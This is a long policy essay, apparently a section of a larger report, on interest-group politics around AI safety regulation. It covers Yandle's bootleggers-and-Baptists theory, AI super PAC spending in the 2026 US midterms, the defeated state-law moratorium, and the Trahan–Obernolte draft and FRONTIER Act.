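*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains support for regulation using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. The two groups did not have to coordinate, and a politician could please both while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons.

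Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle made the stronger claim that social regulation lasts only when both kinds of group demand it. Baptists supply the moral argument and bootleggers supply the money. The Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to.

The two groups disagree about details. Bootleggers would never have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted only to limit who could sell alcohol. Yandle's best modern case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States did too, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. As in the two-firm example, a cheaper rule might have cleaned the air just as well,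 but eastern coal producers would not have supported it.

Yandle lists signs that a bootlegger has influenced a rule, such as a requirement to use a particular technology or stricter terms for new firms than for existing ones. An AI law would be suspect on these grounds if it required one company's testing method or exempted models already on sale. A law like SB 53, which lets each developer write its own safety plan, gives a bootlegger fewer ways to disadvantage competitors, but it also lets a developer write a plan that requires very little.

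The theory is weaker for judging whether a rule is good. When courts and regulators restricted logging on federal land in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl, lumber prices rose and the timber company Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in a quarter, 81 per cent more than a year earlier. Yandle offers this as an excellent example of his theory. But Weyerhaeuser's profits are not evidence that it caused the restrictions, or that the owl should have gone unprotected. Almost any rule makes money for somebody, and Yandle himself remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere.

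### Firms that can adapt

Climate policy provides better evidence on when firms change sides. For about thirty years, carmakers, steelmakers and electricity companies joined oil and gas producers in opposing serious cuts in emissions. In *The Decarbonization Bargain*, Kupzok and Nahm (2024) study why many of these companies began to break with the oil and gas producers in the late 2010s. They compare Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, using more than 200 policy statements by industry associations and interviews with 17 industry representatives.

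The firms that left could stay in business without carbon. A carmaker can sell electric cars, and a steelmaker can replace its furnaces. These changes carry large costs, but they may give the firms an advantage over slower rivals. An oil company that stops selling oil, by contrast, has to replace its main business.

Most firms that could adapt did so only after deep emissions cuts began to look unavoidable. In 2016 German industry groups blocked a coal phase-out and a combustion-engine ban, but failed to stop a government pledge to cut emissions by 80 to 95 per cent by 2050. Two years later their main association published a study of the business opportunities in cutting emissions. In 2019 parliament made net-zero emissions a legal target, and three days later the association joined the trade unions in calling for heavy public spending, much of it on decarbonisation. In the United States,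 General Motors had opposed stricter emissions rules under two presidents. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, it promised to sell only electric vehicles by 2035 and asked for federal aid.

In the American case, money became available just as regulation came to seem inevitable, so it is hard to say which persuaded General Motors. The two are easier to separate in the British case. The net-zero law meant that steelmakers had to cut emissions by 96 to 100 per cent by 2050, rather than the 40 to 50 per cent they had expected. British industry groups changed their position around the time the law passed, even though the government was then offering far less money than Germany's. They hoped for subsidies, but the prospect of a binding target seems to have influenced them first.

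These industries had not become environmentalists, and Kupzok and Nahm expect them to keep opposing policies that only penalise pollution, such as a carbon price. Some American power producers held out because they had recently invested in coal plants that they could not easily convert. The US Chamber of Commerce said little because its members were divided, with oil companies on one side and firms that wanted the subsidies on the other. Its silence helped climate advocates, and a similar split could quieten the technology trade associations, which generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

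The AI firms best able to adapt to regulation are probably developers that keep their models on their own servers. Open-model developers lose control of a model once they release it, so they are more like coal plant owners. The history of climate policy suggests that the first group will come to support regulation when some binding rule looks certain, but Congress has not yet given them that certainty.

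### European developers and the AI Act

European developers did face a law that was very likely to pass. In 2023, as EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act, some developers sought exemptions. The best-known was Mistral, a French start-up founded that year. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister known as a critic of the technology industry, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Two of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study independently brought up this case. Other experts mentioned efforts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that the strictest duties would apply to fewer models.

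Lobbyists appealed to national interest, and in November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that the EU AI Act rely on codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of binding duties. The final Act does impose binding duties, but they are lighter for open-source models unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A small newcomer thus fought the law with its national government's support. This fits the usual story about capture in that regulation hurts newcomers most, but it fits badly with the idea that newcomers are too weak politically to resist. Stigler had noticed that small firms tend to have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. A start-up that a government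 regards as its country's best hope in AI can have a lot of influence.

### Callander's race

Callander explains why a legislator's chance to regulate AI may shrink with time. His premise is that people learn most of what they know about a technology's harms by using it. Laboratory tests reveal some dangers in advance, but the effects on society appear only as the technology spreads. Companies may know more than the government, but their hope of profit gives them reason to withhold bad news. A regulator who wants to learn about these harms must therefore let the industry grow.

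Growth also gives the industry political power, which according to Callander depends on four things:

- numbers, meaning the votes of people who work in the industry or supply it
- message, meaning how much sympathy the public has for it
- money
- coverage, meaning whether its supporters live where the electoral system makes their votes count

As these accumulate, the legislator becomes less able to pass a rule, even as she learns more about which rule to pass.

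AI companies have plenty of money, but they employ relatively few people, and those people are concentrated in a few places. The public has also become less receptive to their message. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 election, cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Callander allows for this, since he says market power does not turn into political power at a fixed rate. But the public has turned against the industry while it is still growing, which makes the race less one-sided than his conclusion suggests.

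The first of Callander's two remedies is to shield regulation from politics by giving it to an independent agency, preferably a new one devoted to AI. In the US Senate, opponents would normally need 60 votes to abolish such an agency by law. Congress could also name one existing agency in advance, so that companies could not shop around for the friendliest regulator. Callander admits that the industry might capture the agency. The 60-vote rule also makes the agency hard to create. His model for the agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he wishes had existed before the abuses it was set up to prevent. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered that bureau to stop most of its work, without repealing the law that created it.

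The second remedy is to shape the industry so that no firm holds all four sources of power. For example, a regulator might keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. At best, the separate firms would also compete in politics and reveal what they know about the technology as they lobbied against one another. But a government strong enough to split up AI companies would probably be strong enough to regulate them directly. The firms could also coordinate through a trade association, which Olson's theory predicts would be easy for a small group.

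### The 2026 election contest

The American midterms produced political competition between AI interests. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Scripps News puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from the Anthropic gifts that cannot be spent on elections.

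| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59 per cent) | 41 (85 per cent) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's post-election tally, taken when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own spending total. Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a separate tracker that counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The larger totals may include state races and other costs.

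Much of the money went into the New York primary that Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used official filings to put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

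Defeating one candidate may have mattered less than frightening others. Before the vote, the researcher Molly White said in WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* that a single junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She expected whichever side won to use the result as a threat. Party leaders advised members to take no position on AI, which is some sign that this worked. But the race also mobilised safety advocates. In October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group.

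OpenAI's employees also turned against the spending. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from staff. AI companies compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, so their employees can pressure executives in a way that workers at a 1960s carmaker could not. The staff's objection cost Leading the Future more than Public First spent on Bores, though it did not make OpenAI support any particular law.

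Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If, hypothetically, 35 of its 48 candidates would have won without help, it won only 6 of the other 13 races, a lower rate than Public First's. Both networks avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future did spend more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

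Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support on AI policy. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whom the group spent over $2 million to help elect governor of Florida, has supported state regulations that its funders oppose. Public First has backed more committed winners, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

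The two networks also need different things from Congress. To pass most laws, Public First needs a majority in the House, 60 senators and a president who will sign the bill. Forty-one senators can block most bills, and Leading the Future can often get what it wants from a few well-placed members, who may only need to weaken a bill or let it lapse. Donating to a safe incumbent can therefore be worthwhile if the member later listens to the donor. To measure whether donations have this effect, a researcher would have to compare how funded and unfunded members with similar records vote on AI bills, and which amendments they propose.

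The industry also spends money on lobbying, which can continue long after the new members of Congress take their seats. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, almost as much as Leading the Future spent on the midterms.

### The charge of capture

Critics of safety regulation think that Yandle's theory describes it exactly. The R Street Institute casts safety advocates as the Baptists, most of them sincere, and the large AI companies as the bootleggers. It says that the lead in AI has passed among five or six firms, with about ten more close behind, and that the price of a given level of quality has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. A company facing such competition might welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and it could cite fears about safety to ask for them without looking greedy. The institute would rely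 on private governance, in which insurers and standards bodies compete to reassure customers.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study were mostly worried about the opposite outcome, that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another said that developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business, so they were not trying to protect one. That second answer is now dated, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning large stock-market listings by mid-2026.

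Neither side has measured how AI rules affect competition. R Street argues that large companies have a motive to support regulation, but it does not identify an AI safety law that kept a smaller competitor out, and laws that exempt cheaper models are poorly suited to keeping competitors out. Wei and colleagues collected expert opinions in early 2024, and none of their experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The institute's alternative also has a problem, because customers will pay for assurance that a product works for them but have much less reason to pay to protect strangers from an attack that somebody else carries out with it.

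Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest, which makes capture harder to prove. Anthropic's support for a bill is therefore not evidence of capture unless the bill harms the public interest. The same test applies to Leading the Future, because a company that successfully lobbies to weaken a good rule has captured policy just as much as one that shuts out its rivals.

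Safety advocates who accept a company's help should still worry about how much regulation it will support. A developer that already tests its models can appear to make a concession by backing a law that requires those tests, even though it would have to change almost nothing to comply. If advocates then treat its approval as proof that the law is strong enough, the law will demand no more than the leading firms already do. Advocates can guard against this by deciding what they want from a bill before asking which companies will support it. They should also press for at least some duties that their corporate allies do not already meet.

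## Broad alliances and narrow bargains

Groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI can also find allies outside the industry. Child-safety organisations, unions, consumer groups and conservatives who distrust large technology companies all want more control over AI, and in 2025 they helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws. A year later, when two members of Congress proposed a federal safety law that would displace some state laws, these groups found it harder to agree.

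### Why blocking is easier

A group can join a campaign against a bill as long as it prefers the status quo to that bill. Its partners can oppose the bill for different reasons, without agreeing on an alternative. Partners in a campaign to pass a law have to agree on a text, and every partner whose support is essential must prefer that text to the status quo.

Suppose a coalition has three partners: a child-safety group that wants limits on chatbots for minors, a union that wants protection against layoffs, and a third group that wants audits of frontier models to prevent catastrophes. States can currently pass AI laws, and there is no federal one. Each partner hopes to win something from the states, so each would see losing state laws as a drawback. The table shows which of five hypothetical federal bills each partner would prefer to the status quo.

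| Federal bill | Child-safety group | Union | Catastrophic-risk group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaces all state AI laws, with nothing in return | No | No | No |
| Frontier audits, and displaces all state AI laws | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot limits, and displaces all state AI laws | Yes | No | No |
| Layoff protection, and displaces all state AI laws | No | Yes | No |
| All three protections, and displaces no state laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

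The three partners will work together against a ban on state laws that offers them nothing in return. If the bill gives one partner what it most wants, that partner will support it and the other two will oppose it. All three would support a bill that gives each of them what it most wants, but that bill would also give frontier developers, chatbot companies and employers a reason to oppose it together, and blocking a bill is easier than passing one.

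Partners may tolerate a bill that leaves them no better or worse off. Suppose a bill required frontier audits and displaced only the states' own audit laws. The child-safety group and the union would lose nothing, so they would have little reason to work for the bill, or to fight it unless they thought they could win something by holding out.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one. That usually helps industry, but in the fight over federal preemption it helped safety advocates, because they wanted to keep the state laws already in place.

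### Shared beliefs and shared tactics

The political scientist Paul Sabatier tried to explain which alliances last. He set out his advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. In this framework, an advocacy coalition is made up of officials, researchers and interest groups who share beliefs about an area of policy and coordinate over many years. Sabatier sorted those beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field, and include views on how serious a problem is and whether government or the market should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets and programme design, and people revise them fairly readily.

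He expected allies with the same policy core beliefs to stay together for a decade or so, even while they argued over details. He expected groups that shared only a tactic or a short-term interest to drift apart once it stopped serving them.

Child-safety groups, unions and catastrophic-risk groups all believe that government should regulate AI companies, but they disagree about which harms matter most. Members of the alliance also oppose preemption for different reasons. Conservatives who think Washington should not overrule the states oppose it on principle, while a catastrophic-risk group might gladly trade state laws for a stronger federal one. On Sabatier's account, the alliance should therefore hold against a proposal that only bans state laws and weaken once Congress offers something in return.

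This prediction is hard to test, because observers often infer a group's core beliefs from its behaviour. If a union accepts a deal, someone can always say that its opposition was only tactical. The alliance is also less than two years old, which is too young to test Sabatier's claim about what happens over decades.

### How the moratorium failed

The ban on state AI laws began as section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 budget bill. Hung (2026) quotes the original wording, under which "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" aimed at AI. The ban would have lasted ten years. The House passed the bill by a single vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

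In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so opponents of the moratorium could not rely on the usual 60-vote requirement. Even with every Democrat on their side, they needed four Republicans, because Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the moratorium, redrafted the clause to fit the Senate's budget rules. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes the redrafted clause as a threat to take federal funding from states that enforced AI regulations.

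State officials objected because they would lose power. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the clause, and 260 state legislators did the same in June. Seventeen Republican governors followed. Child-safety groups feared that states would have to stop enforcing laws on chatbots and on sexual images made with AI. Unions such as the Teamsters wanted states to stay free to regulate AI at work, including driverless trucks. Musicians wanted to keep a 2024 Tennessee law against imitating a singer's voice with AI. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon saw the clause as a favour to companies they already distrusted.

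Catastrophic-risk groups wanted to protect the frontier safety bills then before the California and New York legislatures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly. Leicht calls the alliance against the ban "almost impossibly broad", with some members who would fit in at a Democratic convention and others who would fit in on Breitbart News's editorial board.

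Cruz tried to split the coalition. At the end of June he agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups thought companies would use that condition to attack the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew from the deal after about a day. Cruz had offered her allies only a conditional exemption for some of the laws they already had, so they still preferred the status quo.

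Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Cruz himself voted for the amendment, which suggests that the margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote for a losing cause. The alliance had needed four Republicans, and nobody knows how many more would have joined it in a close vote.

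Butler reports that Cruz called the idea "not at all dead" in September, and that a second attempt at preemption was failing in Congress in December. President Trump meanwhile turned to an executive order. In March 2026 Blackburn proposed her own preemption bill. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the bill would displace state laws and protect children, intellectual property and conservative speech. Blackburn had defeated the moratorium, but she would accept preemption if her own constituents got enough in return.

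### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Both had made concessions, as Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, which offered essentially nothing in place of state laws, but now accepted substantial federal duties. Trahan had long wanted more oversight of AI but now accepted broad preemption. She said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

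The draft covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their main duties would have been to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model, and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would have received $100 million a year to run the system. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people used those models.

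Bullock thought the federal duties would improve on the state laws they copied. California requires a safety plan but sets no minimum quality, so Elon Musk's xAI can comply with a cursory one. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but developers pay the auditors and the standards are vague, so auditors have an incentive to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards.

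How much state law this bargain would displace depended on how courts read the preemption clause. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarise their training data, and part of a law on labelling AI content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Bullock expected courts to strike down more than the frontier laws, but there was no precedent for how much more, because no existing preemption statute used the phrase "specifically regulating". He concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written.

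Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. But NetChoice, which also represents technology companies, thought the audits would endanger trade secrets. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the conservative congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge as critics. The Democrats who chaired their party's House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for dialogue.

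In the earlier table, the catastrophic-risk group accepts a bill that gives it audits and displaces state laws, but most of the real groups did not accept the draft. The Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but rejected the preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began advertising in Trahan's state before the draft was released. Leicht complains that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. These groups may have agreed with Bullock that the draft would do more harm than good. They may also have expected better terms later, or wanted to stay loyal to their allies.

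On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court. Legislators of any party like to keep their own powers, so even with its near-even party split, the letter is weak evidence that its signers would vote for the same safety law.

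### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan, Obernolte and the same four co-sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They moved the provisions on jobs, education and research into separate bills. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's requirements increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's risks and report critical incidents. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and pass a yearly audit.

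The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must keep an independent assessor with access to their unredacted records. If the assessor finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model for up to 45 days, or for 90 days at a time after a formal finding.

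The July bill displaced far fewer state laws. It barred states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for businesses that use AI and their laws of general application. The bill therefore changed little for child-safety groups and unions.

This won over one prominent opponent, Public Knowledge, which had objected in June that the preemption reached too far but had offered to work on the text. After the rewrite, Public Knowledge called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Another release from her office, *What They're Saying*, collects praise from people at nine organisations, including the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Now. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".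 Trahan is a sponsor of the bill and her office chose these quotations, and several of the people quoted also asked for changes. None of those quoted represented a union or a technology trade association.

ARI remained critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson pointed out that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market in independent auditors would take years to set up. The new freeze had no end date, whereas the June one would have expired after three years. He also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but proposed solving the timing problem by leaving the state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

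In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On the 19th Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

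| Version | State laws it would displace | Who accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June draft | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Two trade associations, but few safety, union or consumer groups |
| July bill | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk, with no end date | Public Knowledge, and several safety groups with reservations |
| November outline | Only laws less protective than the bill | Trahan, but not yet Obernolte |

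Floor preemption removes most of the benefit industry hoped to get, because a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, says companies need a harmonised national approach, which a floor would not provide. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also asks who would decide which law is more protective. If a state required yearly audits by its own inspectors and the federal law required constant assessment by a private firm, a court might have trouble deciding which was more protective.

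At the start of December, Trahan had not released the full text. H.R. 9925 had been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In a 1 December discussion reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Alan Butler did not expect a federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that one would be comprehensive.

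House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. It has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. It gives the two parties a place to negotiate bills, but joining does not commit members to vote for them.

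### Republican support in Utah

Democrats will have at least 56 Senate seats in January, so a safety bill may need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and then President Trump's signature. Utah shows how hard that could be. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in a Republican-controlled legislature. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill that offered something to several partners. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, if minors could use their popular chatbots, publish a child-protection plan. It would also have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

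The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate, and Fiefia says he withdrew it. Legislatures drop bills for many reasons, so the White House letter may not have been decisive. But Republicans who had let the bill through committee did not pass it once a Republican president objected. A Republican legislator risks little by signing a letter defending state powers, as Fiefia and 97 others did in June, but risks much more by voting for a law that the president has singled out for opposition.

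That risk may be smaller than it looks. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring HB 286 back. The result shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, though it doesn't show how voters felt about the bill, which many may never have heard of.

### Did the alliance refuse a good deal?

Leicht thinks the alliance that defeated the moratorium is now making safety laws harder to pass. His argument starts from the claim that the June draft offered real safety gains. Bullock agrees but thinks the loss of state laws outweighed them. If Bullock is right, safety groups had good reason to reject the draft even if they expected nothing better, whereas Leicht's view implies that they were gambling on better terms.

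Whether a safety group should hold out for a stronger law depends on how likely that law is to pass. Suppose the group values the June deal at 40 points, a stronger law at 100 and the status quo at zero. Its choice matters only if its support would get the June deal passed. In that case, refusing means giving up a certain 40 points for a chance of 100, so the group should refuse only if it thinks the stronger law has more than a 40 per cent chance. The required chance is higher if a disaster might happen during the wait. Trahan had this in mind when she said that Congress must act before the next major incident.

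Defenders of the alliance say the terms improve with time, and in 2026 they did. The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July after their critics objected, and Trahan moved to a floor after the election. But the Democrats' victory probably did more to produce the November terms than the alliance did, and those terms exist only in an outline that the bill's Republican author has not accepted. Callander's argument that AI companies gain political power as they grow is another reason to doubt that the terms will keep improving.

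Leicht also says that most members of the alliance, including unions and child-safety groups, would never trade preemption for narrow safety rules. Public Knowledge's change of position suggests that some groups' objection was to the number of state laws the draft displaced. Bullock had predicted that child-safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only the state frontier laws. It is unclear whether unions would do the same, and they have a reason to hold out because the provisions on jobs are now in separate bills.

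He worries that, in the longer term, politicians who saw the campaign against Trahan will avoid proposing compromises of their own. All six sponsors of the June draft put their names to the July bill, and the new caucus has attracted members from both parties, so the effect cannot have been overwhelming. But it is hard to rule out, because politicians who kept quiet for this reason left no record of it.

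The alliance's defenders also claim that no majority exists without unions and child-safety groups. This is not literally true, since all 44 Republican senators and 16 Democrats would make 60. But Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote, and they are unlikely to put forward one that their main allies are fighting. That is a good reason to avoid harming those allies, but it doesn't mean every safety bill must also include what they want. The July version came close to doing them no harm.

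Safety groups were probably right to turn down the June draft, because seven weeks later they had a bill with most of the same duties and much less preemption. Continued opposition to the July bill is harder to justify. Amendments could fix most of its remaining faults, and the Republican votes needed for a floor may never come. Public Knowledge got further by telling the sponsors what it would accept. ARI has since moved in that direction with *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which lists the minimum conditions a federal law would have to meet.

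## Early successes and the order of reforms

Safety groups that accept a partial law usually hope to strengthen it later. Their chances depend partly on how the first law affects support for the next. Firms that feared the law may find that it costs them little, and its supporters gain something to defend. But legislators may feel that they have already dealt with the problem. Safety groups can try to prevent this complacency through sequencing, which means choosing the order of reforms so that earlier ones build support for later ones.

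### Why people reject reforms they would later support

Olson explained the failure of useful reforms by the power of small, organised groups. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a reform can fail even when every vote counts equally and most people would gain from it, if some of those people do not know in advance that they would gain.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know that they will gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, which is an expected loss of one third. They all vote no, and the reform fails 60 to 40. If it had passed, 60 people would have gained, and a second vote would have kept it by 60 to 40. This can happen even if the voters are rational, do not mind risk, and know in advance that the reform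 would prove popular.

The same uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that proves unpopular. Suppose 10 people know they will gain 4 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 4 and 70 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain one ninth on average, so everybody votes yes. Afterwards, the 70 who lost discover their mistake and can vote to repeal the law, whereas voters who reject a reform never learn who would have gained and so have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that uncertainty about winners and losers favours the status quo.

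They were trying to explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their economies to trade, then became the policy's staunchest defenders once it was in place. Authoritarian governments had imposed those reforms, but a coalition in a democracy has to persuade enough doubters beforehand or find a first step they will tolerate.

Many opponents of SB 1047 resembled the 60 uncertain voters. Start-ups and academics could not be sure the bill would never apply to them, especially while it gave a proposed state agency the power to set the threshold for fine-tuned models. Once such a law is in force, most of them will find that it costs them nothing. Frontier developers, however, knew from the start that they would have compliance costs. Experience with a safety law should therefore reduce the opposition, but the best-funded opponents may remain.

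### Starting with the easier reform

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled how a government should order a large set of economic reforms, with Eastern Europe's transition in mind. In their model, people don't know how well the reforms will work overall or how they will fare personally. They found that a gradual programme may be easier to start than one introduced all at once, and that the best order creates constituencies for further reform.

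Starting with one part of a reform can win more support partly because voters can reverse it. Suppose most voters think a two-part reform is equally likely to gain them 10 or lose them 14. If both parts must be adopted together and can't be repealed, these voters expect to lose 2, so they oppose the reform. Now suppose they can try one part, learn from it how the whole reform would turn out, and repeal it if the whole would hurt them, for a total loss of 2. They then have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 2, an expected gain of 4, so they support the trial.

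It helps to start a reform programme with its more popular part, because the people who benefit then have something to protect. If that part works poorly without the rest, they may accept a later reform they dislike to keep what they gained. A government that starts with the unpopular part asks voters to accept the drawbacks before they have seen any benefit.

Making a law easy to repeal helps it pass but also helps opponents remove it. In an earlier working-paper version of their article, Dewatripont and Roland suggest that gradual reform may become harder to reverse if people invest in response to it. Similarly, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article of the same title, argues that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it if they had known in advance how it would affect them.

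For this to happen, the first reform has to be large enough to change what people do. Fernandez and Rodrik's model implies that people will not find it worthwhile to adapt to a small reform, or to one they expect voters to reverse soon. Fernandez and Rodrik add that a large reform may frighten people who dislike risk. An AI law that only made developers publish documents they had already written would be easy to pass, but it would create no auditing firms and few compliance jobs, so few people would have a reason to defend it.

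Gradual reform also takes time. In trade policy, waiting means a few years of lost income, whereas the harm from waiting on AI includes any disaster that the later, stronger law would have prevented. People who expect dangerous systems soon therefore have less reason to start small.

### Evidence from climate policy

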